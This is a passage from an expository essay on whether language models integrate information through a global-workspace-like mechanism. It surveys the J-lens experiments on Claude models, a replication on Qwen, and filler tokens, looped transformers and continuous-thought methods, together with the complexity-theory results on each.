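Four versions of the model gave the "hospital" type of answer in 97% of cases after the switch, compared with 0.4% without it. The result depended on training as well as design. Two other workspace models differed only in their training data, but one combined the message with its own knowledge and the other passed on a finished answer. A third model barely used its broadcast. The same point applies to chains of thought, though He and Wu didn't test them. A decoder's design lets a written token reach every layer, but the model has to learn what the layers do with it.

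The cups and pointer-chasing examples fit the last condition well. The token "3" determines what the next swap will do to the ball, and in pointer chasing the last written entry determines where the model looks next. This is the succession of queries that Butlin and his co-authors have in mind, and the token loop achieves it better than Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen's router, which has no access to the workspace. In ordinary prose, though, one token rarely determines what the model should fetch. After the word "the", the next query depends on the rest of the sentence and often on the rest of the page, so the whole text is the better candidate in this case.

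Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini change the conditions for a workspace in ways that both help and hurt the case for the token loop. They drop the requirement that the workspace itself be small. They argue that a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would be conscious of more, not unconscious. They still require competition for entry, and broadcast only to "sufficiently many" modules. On these terms, a growing text is no longer a problem in itself. However, the workspace must both maintain its contents and manipulate them, for instance by making them more coherent. A text only stores what the network has written. Any manipulation happens inside the forward passes, in the same layers that would have to count as the modules.

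### Workspaces built around a model

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini come closest to the view that written text can be a workspace, but they discuss a different system, the language agent. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores its beliefs, plans and observations as sentences. Their main example is a 2023 simulation by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, in which such agents live in a virtual town called Smallville. Each agent has a "memory stream", a file that records everything the agent perceives, plans and concludes. A retrieval function selects the most recent, important and relevant entries and passes them to the model.

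Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that writing things down and reading them back is not enough. In their view, the Smallville agents fall short because everything enters the memory stream without competing for a place, and because a single store takes the place of what should be several parallel modules. The agents select content only when they read from the stream, which is also how attention selects from a chain of thought.

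The agent they propose instead has separate modules for perception, for beliefs, and for desires and plans, each of which rates its own contents. A "competition function" regularly selects 50 items that may enter a central workspace. In their illustration, 10 places go to the most salient perceptions, and the other 40 go to beliefs, desires and plans, ranked by importance, recency and relevance to the situation. The workspace uses these items to make plans and choose actions, and sends the results back to every module except perception, which only sends information in. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini allow this because they don't require broadcast to every module.

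They conclude that if global workspace theory is correct, such an agent would be conscious in the access sense and would also have experiences. The language model does all the information processing, but the surrounding program creates the bottleneck and the broadcast. They discuss the objection that a network of about ten neurons, which few people would call conscious, could also meet conditions like theirs. They have some sympathy with this objection, but reply that language agents probably have whatever the network lacks, such as the capacity to think or act.

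David Chalmers is more cautious about written tokens. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, he considers the objection that language models lack the feedback loops many theories of consciousness require. He replies in part that they have "a limited form of recurrence", because their past outputs return as inputs, but he doesn't call this token loop a workspace. He also reports the common observation that standard language models don't seem to have a global workspace, and he counts this among the stronger reasons to doubt that they are conscious.

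Chalmers thinks developers could add a workspace, and that some extended models already come close to having one. Systems that handle images, sound and text often connect the modules for the different formats through a space with fewer dimensions, which he thinks looks much like a global workspace. This space consists of vectors, so the system can use it without writing anything. He made these remarks in 2022 and 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length in text. Models now feed their outputs back in as input many more times, but still one token at a time.

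Neither Chalmers nor Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that a language model can integrate content only by writing. Even in the agent that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini designed, the workspace doesn't have to contain words. They suggest that an agent built on a multimodal model could put images there.

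## The view that integration happens within one forward pass

One forward pass can join facts from a prompt, and some researchers think its layers do most of the integrating, with written tokens only extending that work. The main evidence comes from Anthropic. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) searched several of the company's Claude models for representations that a model could put into words if asked. They found that these representations also carry intermediate results of reasoning that the model never writes down.

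### The Jacobian lens

At the last layer, a fixed matrix $W_U$ turns the residual stream into a score for every token. Earlier layers may hold the same information in a different format, so applying $W_U$ there often produces nonsense. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first translates the earlier layer's residual stream into the last layer's format.

Suppose we change the vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ very slightly. The final vectors at this position and all later ones then change too. For small enough changes the effect is linear, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over positions $t$, over positions $t'$ from $t$ onward, and over 1,000 prompts resembling training text:

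$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right]$$

Multiplying a middle-layer vector by $J_\ell$ puts it into the format of the last layer. The model's usual output step then converts it into a ranked list of tokens:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Each token also has a J-lens vector, its row in the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. Adding this vector to the residual stream makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later.

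The averaging separates a representation's usual effect on the model's output from its effect in one particular text. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening the model's representation of a spider should make "8" more likely. Over a thousand unrelated texts, effects like this mostly cancel out, leaving the model more likely to output "spider".

An older method, the logit lens, skips the translation and applies $W_U$ directly, which works well only in late layers. Another, the tuned lens, learns a translation by predicting the model's output, and tends to show the final answer instead of the steps before it. In his commentary on the paper, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains that a learned prediction includes whatever the model will probably work out next. A derivative describes a change too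 small to set off further processing, so it comes closer to showing what is in the vector now. Nanda also notes that much of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from counting later tokens. For example, "basketball" is rarely the next word after "Michael Jordan" but often comes up soon.

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than entries in its residual stream, so there are many ways to write any vector as a sum of J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that a *few* J-lens vectors can reach, with no negative weights:

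$$a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_k v_k, \qquad a_i \ge 0$$

They usually cap $k$ at 25. The J-space component of a vector is the nearest point of this kind, and it never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in a layer. They number layers by percentage of depth. The readout is mostly noise up to about layer 38, and after about layer 92 it shows little except the next token. The experiments concern the layers in between.

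### Intermediate results that stay inside the network

Opus 4.5, one of the larger Claude models, correctly answers "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" without writing any steps. At the prompt's last position, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 do not appear in the J-lens readout in the first third of the network. They then rise together, and around layer 71 they separate in the order the calculation requires. The number 21 reaches the top of the readout first, 42 follows about eight layers later, and 49 reaches the top only at the end. Gurnee and colleagues patched activations at different depths and report that each number affects the answer at about the depth where the lens shows it.

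To test whether a model uses an intermediate result, they also exchanged it for another one. For two tokens $s$ and $t$, put their J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$. The two numbers in $c = V^{\dagger} h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, measure how much of each the residual stream contains. The intervention swaps the two numbers, written $\sigma(c)$, and leaves everything perpendicular to the two vectors alone:

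$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal's name appears in the prompt or the output. On 50 two-step questions, a random swap of this kind produced the matching answer in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number. If the vector for "spider" simply contained some of the vector for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

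In a further test, Gurnee and colleagues found concept representations without the J-lens, by averaging activations over different prompts that imply the same concept. They then split each representation into its J-space component and the remainder. On 90 two-step questions, swapping only the J-space component changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, although it carries just 10–15% of the variance. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%. That figure fell to 6% when they held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, so most of the remainder's effect also seems to pass through the J-space.

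A model can also combine a word it has planned with the words that lead up to it. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

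### One concept, several uses

Integration requires a result that different operations can use, so showing that one later step uses "spider" isn't enough. A better test is to make the same replacement across different questions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered each as if the country were China.

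They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category. The swap produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. It failed mainly when the original concept had been weak in the J-space. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or its representations of them may not align with the J-lens vectors. Either explanation is a little hard to reconcile with the sequence of 21, 42 and 49.

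Other operations use the same information without depending on the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the accompanying question. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. This pattern held across eight passages.

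To continue a text with lines of equal width, a model has to track how many characters are in the line, which means combining information from all the words in it. While it does this, no numbers appear in the J-lens readout, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties doesn't move the line break. But when the model is asked how many characters the line has, numbers do appear. In one example, the swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked only for the first letter of the count, the swap changed its answer from F to S.

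When the count only determines where the line breaks, it resembles the information in blindsight. Gurnee and colleagues also make this comparison. Once a question calls for the count, the model can report it or pass it to another operation, which meets the definition of integration used here. This integration happens before the model has written anything.

### Removing the J-space

If flexible reasoning depends on the J-space in general, removing its contents should damage that reasoning and leave routine processing mostly intact. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by removing the residual stream's component along the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, across a band of layers. They left in place the components for the tokens that the intact model was most likely to produce next, because removing those could simply have stopped it from giving its answer.

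With the widest band of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text, judge whether a sentence was acceptable, find an answer in a passage and choose between multiple-choice options about as well as before. But the damage extended well beyond multi-step reasoning. The model did much worse at decoding ciphers, completing analogies, summarising, translating and writing sonnets, scoring well below an intact Haiku 4.5. It also got worse at answering trivia questions.

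On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the same ablation did considerably less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered immediately. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps hold information that the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space. This is plausible, but writing out steps also gives the model many more forward passes in which to recover from the damage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of storing intermediate results in text.

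### Layer depth as a substitute for recurrence

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found everything that global workspace theory describes. Within a pass, the contents of the J-space spread to higher layers and, through attention, to later positions. The brain's recurrent connections return signals to the circuits that produced them, but a forward pass has no such loop. The researchers also didn't find clearly separate modules that work in isolation and compete for entry to the J-space.

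In their commentary on the paper, Dehaene and Naccache call the transformer's lack of recurrence a key difference from the brain. A brain stays active without input, while a transformer only reacts to what it receives. Some signatures of consciousness appear in the brain's resting activity and fade under anaesthesia. They suggest layer depth and the token loop as two substitutes for recurrence, but only depth is available within a single pass.

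The case for depth rests on a simple equivalence. A recurrent network applies the same function again and again, while a transformer applies a new one at each layer:

$$x_{s+1} = f(x_s) \qquad\qquad h_{\ell+1} = f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

If all the $f_\ell$ were the same as $f$, a stack of $L$ layers would carry out exactly $L$ steps of the recurrent network. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a stack can do everything the recurrent network can do in $L$ steps, and more, because its layers can differ. But the stack has only $L$ layers, so it can't take step $L+1$.

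Despite this equivalence, depth has another drawback. A recurrent network can send each result back to the circuit that helped produce it, but a transformer can pass a result from layer 50 only to the layers above. If the weights that store a country's capital are in layer 40, a model that works out the country in layer 50 can't use them in the same pass at that position and needs similar weights higher up. Layers can therefore replace a loop only to the extent that training has put the necessary knowledge and operations at several depths.

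Some effects associated with the human workspace do appear as information moves up the layers. Gurnee and colleagues mixed the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the residual stream changed gradually with the mixture. From about layer 38, it switched sharply from one country to the other. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for such a test because, in people, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness tends to produce either a strong, widespread response or a weak one. Dehaene and Naccache think the result points towards a system with limited capacity, but still don't consider this sudden "ignition" fully demonstrated.

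They also suggested a test of integration over time. Animals can learn to associate a signal with an overlapping event without being conscious of the link, but according to their theory, bridging a gap between the two requires conscious access. In the version designed for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of unrelated words between them. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired Claude's ability to complete the sequence when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent.

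In people, the contents of a workspace fade within seconds unless something sustains them. A transformer can drop a concept from its workspace and use attention to retrieve it from the cache hundreds of tokens later, provided that an earlier layer computed it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expect the contents of a model's workspace to change more abruptly than a person's thoughts.

### A set, a stream or a workspace

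Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long separate three claims that the paper's title runs together:

- **Privileged set:** some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- **Privileged stream:** these representations also form a unified whole, for example because shared mechanisms control what enters and what effects it has.
- **Workspace:** the stream also has the structure that global workspace theory describes, with modules and global broadcast.

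They consider the evidence for a privileged set strong. They are less sure about a stream, because the J-lens selects representations by their effect on future tokens, and the representations may have little else in common. For example, they suggest that one group might be available for arithmetic and another for creative writing, with little influence between them. Each group could still support integration within its own domain, but the model could not easily combine contents across the two.

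Three findings suggest a stream, but none is conclusive. The first is that the J-space seems to have limited capacity. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, but many of them describe the same thing. When Sonnet 4.5 reads a list of unrelated words, only about six of them are present at any position, and only one or two in a single layer. Butlin and his co-authors reply that the lens may miss concepts that have no single-token name, so the real capacity could be larger.

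The results on multi-step reasoning also show earlier contents influencing later ones, as one would expect of a stream. Some attention heads specialise in carrying J-space contents between positions. When Gurnee and colleagues planted a concept in the model while it read a prompt, the model reported the concept in 54% of trials. This fell to 9% after they disabled the top 1% of these heads, and disabling random heads caused no similar drop. But the scores that identify these heads are averages, and a head could get a high score by carrying only part of the J-space. Nobody has explained how a content gets into the J-space.

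The argument that the stream is a workspace depends on modules. In the traditional theory, a process that doesn't receive the broadcast directly still belongs to a module that does. If a network consists of many overlapping circuits instead, it is unclear what a content must reach for its broadcast to count as global. Butlin and his co-authors aren't especially concerned about whether language models meet every condition, since some conditions may be peculiar to human brains. They don't object to the term "workspace", but they point out that it means something different here.

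Some readers object, more basically, that the J-space is not a separate channel, despite what its name suggests. The J-lens vectors span most of the residual stream's dimensions in the middle layers, and only the rule about using a few at a time distinguishes the J-space from the rest of the stream. The swaps may affect some tasks and not others merely because some operations use directions that line up with single words. Dehaene and Naccache acknowledge that their theory predicted dedicated workspace neurons in the brain, but they think such details matter little for machines.

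Integration doesn't require a separate channel, so the objection mainly weakens the comparison with a workspace. The test with the 90 two-step questions is also a partial answer to the objection, since most of the effect of the other directions disappeared when the J-space coordinates couldn't change. However, the intermediate concepts in that test, such as China, had one-word names.

The lens also doesn't show how the model relates concepts to each other, and this limitation matters more for integration. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows only that the three concepts are present. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that their list of separate concepts misses some structure of this kind. The swaps fill part of this gap for two-step questions by showing that changing the animal changes the number. But they don't show how a model would represent the difference between a dog chasing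 a cat and a cat chasing a dog.

### A replication on Qwen

Most of these experiments used Claude models, whose weights are not public. Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to reproduce some of them on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They computed the J-lens from 25 prompts of 128 tokens and had to write new test questions that the model could handle. The results were mixed:

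| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept to change what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Distinct bands of layers | Similar, but less clean |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying a text | Moderate success |
| Finding a concept behind a word in another language | Successful |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
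| Planned rhymes | Failed |
| Intermediate results in arithmetic | Failed |

The experiments in the last three rows come closest to testing integration. Nanda suggests that the factual questions were too easy a test. The vectors for France and Paris may differ mainly by a general direction for "capital city". A model could then work out in parallel that the answer is French and that it is a capital, and add the two, without first identifying the country. He doesn't think this explains the Claude results, because the intermediate swaps took effect earlier there. He attributes the failures on rhymes and arithmetic to possible mistakes by his team or to Qwen's weaker abilities.

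Nanda nevertheless finds the evidence for some kind of working memory inside a forward pass overwhelming. He had expected one because a model that computes $(3+4) \times 2$ in one pass by the obvious method has to represent 7 somewhere, and if many circuits produce and use the number, it makes sense for them to share a format. He declines to judge whether this memory is a global workspace. His replication supports the view that models hold content in a form they can use flexibly, but the evidence for silent multi-step reasoning still comes mainly from Claude.

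### Long chains and the limits of one pass

These results are consistent with the theorems about fixed depth, which rule out a model that handles a growing chain of dependent steps at every length. The J-space experiments use chains of only two or three steps. In the arithmetic example, going from 21 to 42 took about 8% of the depth, so even a pass that spent every layer on such operations could fit in only about a dozen. The first result didn't reach the top of the readout until layer 71, which leaves room for far fewer. Other tasks may use fewer layers per step, but the number of layers still limits how many steps fit in one pass.

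That limit applies to the number of sequential steps, not the amount of content. A single pass can integrate a lot of material in parallel and still fail on a short problem in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

Gurnee and colleagues accept that beyond this limit a model has to write. They suggest treating the writing and rereading of tokens as one of the ways a model uses its workspace. Its reasoning could then continue for as long as it keeps writing, but at regular intervals it would have to pass through a bottleneck much narrower than any in the brain's workspace. Only a result that a lower layer needs next has to pass through this bottleneck, since higher layers can fetch the others from the cache.

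Nanda expects larger and more capable models to do more within a single pass. But the number of layers has grown slowly since GPT-4, so any gain would have to come in large part from fitting more steps into existing layers.

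## The view that serial steps matter but written words do not

A written token does several things for a model at once. It adds a position, with its own vector and its own entry in the KV cache. It carries a result from the last layer back to the first, and it has content that people can read. According to the view in this section, long reasoning depends on the route back to the early layers, and a network can have such a route without writing anything readable. Researchers have studied transformers that separate these functions:

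| | Extra position | Route from late layers to early ones | Readable content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written token | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Filler token, such as a dot | Yes | No | No |
| Looped transformer, which repeats a block of its layers | No | Yes | No |
| Continuous thought, a last-layer vector that becomes the next input | Yes | Yes | No |

The last two designs should fail where a written chain succeeds if long reasoning needed words. Filler dots should be enough if all it needed was extra token positions to compute in.

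### Filler tokens add width

Someone who appends 400 dots to a question knows all of them in advance, so the model can process them in the same forward pass as the question. A chain of operations that runs through the dots still ends after $L$ layers. If the model generates the dots itself, it runs 400 more passes, but each pass receives a dot whatever the previous one computed. (A model could signal something by when it stops, but a fixed number of dots rules that out.)

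Blank tokens such as dots give the model more places to compute in parallel. For example, suppose the model must decide whether a list of 100 bits contains three evenly spaced 1s. There are a million ways to pick three places in order, and a million blank tokens could check one each. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) builds a general method from this idea. Each blank token uses division with remainder to work out from its own position which three places to check, and attention looks up the bits there. An attention head then checks whether any third place completes a given pair by averaging the results from the 100 blank tokens that share the pair. A single success makes the average 1/100, so the model only has to test whether the average exceeds 1/200.

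With $n^k$ blank tokens, a transformer can evaluate any formula about $k$ places in the prompt that uses only "for some place", "for every place" and majority votes. Formulas of this kind describe exactly the problems in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that fixed-depth transformers with log precision, averaging attention and polynomially many blank tokens solve exactly the problems in TC0. Researchers already knew that blank tokens could not take a transformer beyond TC0, but they did not know that blank tokens could let it solve every problem in TC0. Unless TC0 equals NC1, no polynomial number of blank tokens lets such a model combine sequences of permutations of five objects at every length.

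London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, used blank tokens to evaluate circuits. Each blank token stands for a gate or a wire, and two layers of the network evaluate one level of the circuit. The first layer copies values onto the wires, and the second combines them at the gates. A 60-layer model could therefore evaluate 30 levels, with a great many gates in each. Li and colleagues instead had a transformer write one token per gate, which puts no limit on the number of levels.

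London and Kanade also proved that filler, in the form of pause tokens, can add computational power. If numbers have a constant number of bits and vectors grow with the logarithm of the prompt's length $n$, a transformer without pause tokens can compute only part of AC0. With polynomially many pause tokens, it can compute all of AC0. The proof shows that a circuit needs at most about $n^k$ gates, for some fixed $k$, to simulate the model without pause tokens, while some functions in AC0 need more. This argument allows a different network for every prompt length. For networks generated by a single procedure, they have a weaker result, which fixes the number of layers and allows slightly more than polynomially many pause tokens. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), the classes that padded transformers reach depend little on the type of attention, the width or the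 uniformity condition, as long as each position has enough memory to store its own index.

Filler cannot replace depth in general. London and Kanade show that for any number of layers, some larger number solves more problems, even when both models have polynomially many pause tokens. On particular tasks, though, filler may reduce the number of layers needed, because it gets around the causal mask. Merrill and Sabharwal arrange the blank tokens in blocks as long as the prompt, one for each layer, so that every position in a block can attend to the whole previous block. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, a masked transformer with $L \cdot n$ blank tokens can reproduce an unmasked one with $L$ layers. The long chains of lookups that Chen and colleagues studied are hard for masked transformers but take an unmasked one relatively few layers, so in principle filler could let a masked model solve them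 in relatively few layers too.

### Filler tokens in trained models

Early experiments with filler tokens were discouraging. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) recounts that replacing the chain of thought with dots did not help commercial models in 2023. In 2024, Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only if they also trained on written chains whose parts could be computed in parallel. Another group found that pause tokens helped if a model had them throughout pretraining, but gave mixed results if they appeared only in fine-tuning.

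Repeating the whole prompt worked better in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025), which tested seven models without reasoning in early 2025. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never significantly reduced it. When asked for the 25th of 50 names, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite improved from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length with periods did not help. The mask probably explains the difference. When the names come before the question, the model has to process them in the first copy without access to the question, but in the second copy every name can draw on it.

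When the models reasoned step by step, repetition made no significant difference in 22 of 28 tests. Models often begin their reasoning by restating the question anyway. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen2.5-32B, which gained 3.1 points from repetition when it had to answer directly and 0.7 points with default prompts.

More recent models also benefit from filler that has nothing to do with the question. Brauer and colleagues credit this finding to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who tested Gemini and Claude models. On questions that chain three facts, counting to 300 before the answer raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%. Brauer and colleagues then found gains in two open models, neither of which had special training with filler:

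| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a recalled fact, such as the age at which Mozart died | 54% → 72% | |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give a letter of a name the model has to recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The filler had to come after the question. Dots, numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences helped less.

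With open models, the researchers could also use the logit lens to examine what happened at the dots. When DeepSeek V3 added two numbers it had to recall, the first was readable at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. In examples the model got wrong, both numbers were still readable but the sum was not, so the model had recalled the facts and failed to combine them.

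To test whether the model used this content, Brauer and colleagues replaced the cache entries at the dots with those from a question about a different fact. That question's answer rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking, and the model gave it in 13% of cases. This is good evidence that a model can hold and use intermediate results at positions whose tokens mean nothing.

In the equations task, the intermediate values appeared across the dots in the same order of depth as in a single pass without them. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its reasoning, each value instead appeared just before the token that stated it. The comparison is visual and covers only one task, but it is what one would expect if the dots spread the work over more positions without lengthening the chain of steps. The equations involve only about four operations in a row, which 60 layers can accommodate, so the theorems neither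 predict the gain nor rule it out.

Better accuracy with filler does not by itself show that a model used the extra positions to work on the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, had 13 models count to 100 before answering. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 46% to 57% on nested arithmetic and from 72% to 82% on four-digit multiplication. Others improved on only one of the tasks or on neither. The best filler varied across models. Counting to 100 did not help Qwen3-235B, but a list of animal names helped it considerably on a third task, which was to count the variables in a piece of code.

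The researchers then stopped Qwen's filler from attending to any earlier text, and some of the improvement on multiplication remained, even though the filler positions could no longer compute anything about the question. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler may also help by shifting attention or changing the answer's position. The cache transplants are therefore much stronger evidence of integration than the accuracy figures. The tasks in both kinds of experiment were short, and Baherwani and colleagues note that the gains from filler were small compared with those from a written chain of thought.

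### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer adds serial steps without adding positions. It runs the vectors through the same block of layers repeatedly, using the output of each pass as the input to the next. It produces a token only after the last pass, and the number of passes can depend on the length of the prompt.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that about $\log_2 n$ repetitions are enough to recognise any regular language, which includes combining permutations of five objects. The network combines neighbouring pairs as a circuit of logarithmic depth does, with one repetition for each round. Their looped version has a block of eight layers followed by nine final layers, so for 1,024 permutations it runs $8 \times 10 + 9 = 89$ layers. Much of the block works out which positions take part in the current round, since the same weights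 have to serve every round. If each round can have its own weights, the network needs only

$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers, or 45 for 1,024 permutations and 85 for a million.

Repeating the block can do more than writing the same number of tokens, since a chain of thought whose length grows only with $\log n$ leaves a transformer in TC0. Each repetition passes on new vectors at all positions at once, while a written token passes on a single symbol.

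The same approach can decide whether a route leads from one town to another. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ be true if a route of at most $2^\ell$ roads leads from town $i$ to town $j$. Each repetition doubles the distance by looking for a halfway town $k$:

$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) = \text{for some } k:\; B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j)$$

The construction needs a blank token for every combination of $i$, $k$ and $j$. For 100 towns, it uses a million blank tokens but only seven repetitions and 32 layers in total. Fewer repetitions may not be possible. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) relates transformers to networks of machines that each have little memory and exchange messages in rounds. Theorists conjecture that such networks need about $\log n$ rounds for this problem.

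In their paper on padding, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers with polynomially many blank tokens, looped on the order of $(\log n)^d$ times for $d \ge 1$, solve exactly the problems in a class called TC$^d$. This class is defined like TC0, except that the depth of the circuits may grow in proportion to $(\log n)^d$. Together, the TC$^d$ classes make up NC, the problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. If NC is smaller than P, as theorists generally believe, a polynomially long chain of thought can solve problems that these looped models cannot.

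This difference comes from the small number of repetitions, not from the lack of written words. A network with one blank token for each cell of a Turing machine's tape can run the machine for as many steps as it repeats the block, if each repetition updates every cell from its own content and that of its neighbours. The network would lose the speed that makes loops attractive, but it still would not have to write anything before its answer.

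Merrill and Sabharwal tested the value of depth on the even permutations of five objects. They trained transformers on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 permutations and recorded how far into a list each model stayed at least 95% accurate. For models with vectors of length 512, the best results at each depth $d$ closely followed

$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$$

By this formula, a 12-layer model can handle about 55 permutations and a 24-layer model about 310. Widening the network helped far less. With six layers, doubling the length of the vectors added only about seven permutations.

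These were ordinary transformers with different weights in every layer, so the experiment supports the value of depth but doesn't show that looped models are easy to train. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues did train looped models that can use more computation on a reasoning problem by repeating layers. It is less clear that training finds the efficient algorithms in the proofs. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites evidence that transformers have more trouble learning to find routes through larger networks. Brösamle and Eckstein also warn that their result on regular languages overestimates what a transformer will learn.

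### Feeding a vector back

Coconut, a method that Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the step-by-step procedure of a chain of thought but leaves out the choice of a token. Instead, it uses the last vector itself as the next input:

$$x_{i+1}^{(0)} = x_i^{(L)}$$

The model feeds each continuous thought back into its first layer, so $T$ of them allow a chain of up to $L(T+1)$ layers, just as $T$ written tokens do.

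Continuous thoughts can also replace written tokens in the proofs. In Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of a Turing machine, each token records one step, and there are only finitely many possible records. The network could compute the starting vector for the right record in its last layers and feed it back directly. The next pass would then receive the same input as if the model had written the token, so the power of that chain of thought doesn't depend on writing.

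A vector can do something else that a single token cannot, which is to hold several partial answers together. Suppose one-way roads lead from A to B and C, from B to D, and from C to E. Give each town its own vector $e$, all perpendicular to one another, and start with $v_0 = e_A$. In each step, attention compares the current vector with the starting town of every road and fetches the towns at the other end of those that match. Leaving out some rescaling, the result is

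$$v_1 = e_A + e_B + e_C, \qquad v_2 = e_A + e_B + e_C + e_D + e_E$$

To check whether E can be reached, the model takes the dot product of $v_2$ and $e_E$. In 2025, Hanlin Zhu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can search a network this way, using one continuous thought for each additional road a route may have. A written search would have to name the towns one after another, and the one described earlier may need a number of tokens proportional to the square of the number of towns.

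The vector records which towns the search has reached, but not how it got there. To give the route, the model would need to store more or look back at its earlier thoughts. On a long road without branches, the method is also no faster than writing down one town per step.

Current language models don't come with this ability. Baherwani and colleagues point out that methods like Coconut need special training to replace written steps, whereas models can use filler without it. One way to train a model to work without written steps is to remove them gradually during fine-tuning. A model trained this way in 2024 solved over half of the GSM8K problems with no visible reasoning. It couldn't feed hidden states back to its first layer, so it must have done the work in ordinary forward passes. Coconut built on this approach by adding that feedback.

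The feedback makes training slower. When a model learns from a written chain, all the tokens are known beforehand, so it can process them in parallel. Each continuous thought depends on the one before it, so training has to compute them in order and loses much of the parallelism that made transformers practical.

### How much each route can carry

A token from DeepSeek V3's vocabulary of about 129,000 carries at most 17 bits. Each of the model's vectors has about 7,000 entries, so at 16 bits per entry, one vector can store about 112,000 bits, as much as 6,600 tokens. Even with the 8-bit numbers that Brösamle and Eckstein mention for some practical models, a vector could store 56,000 bits. A looped transformer passes on the vector at every position. With vectors of the same length and 16 bits per entry, each repetition could carry up to 6.7 million bits for a 60-token prompt.

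These figures are all upper limits. A token carries 17 bits only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, but many words in ordinary prose are easy to guess from the words before them. Many different vectors will have nearly the same effect on the network, so a vector's usable capacity is probably far below 112,000 bits too. The figures also don't measure how much of this capacity a trained model uses.

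A vector's greater capacity helps with only some problems. The ball's place among five cups takes 3 bits to store, so a vector has no advantage over a written digit. In a search, the model may have to store any subset of $n$ towns, which takes $n$ bits. A single vector could do this for thousands of towns, whereas a written chain would have to spread the list over many tokens. But even a vector of 112,000 bits can't distinguish all the subsets of 200,000 towns.

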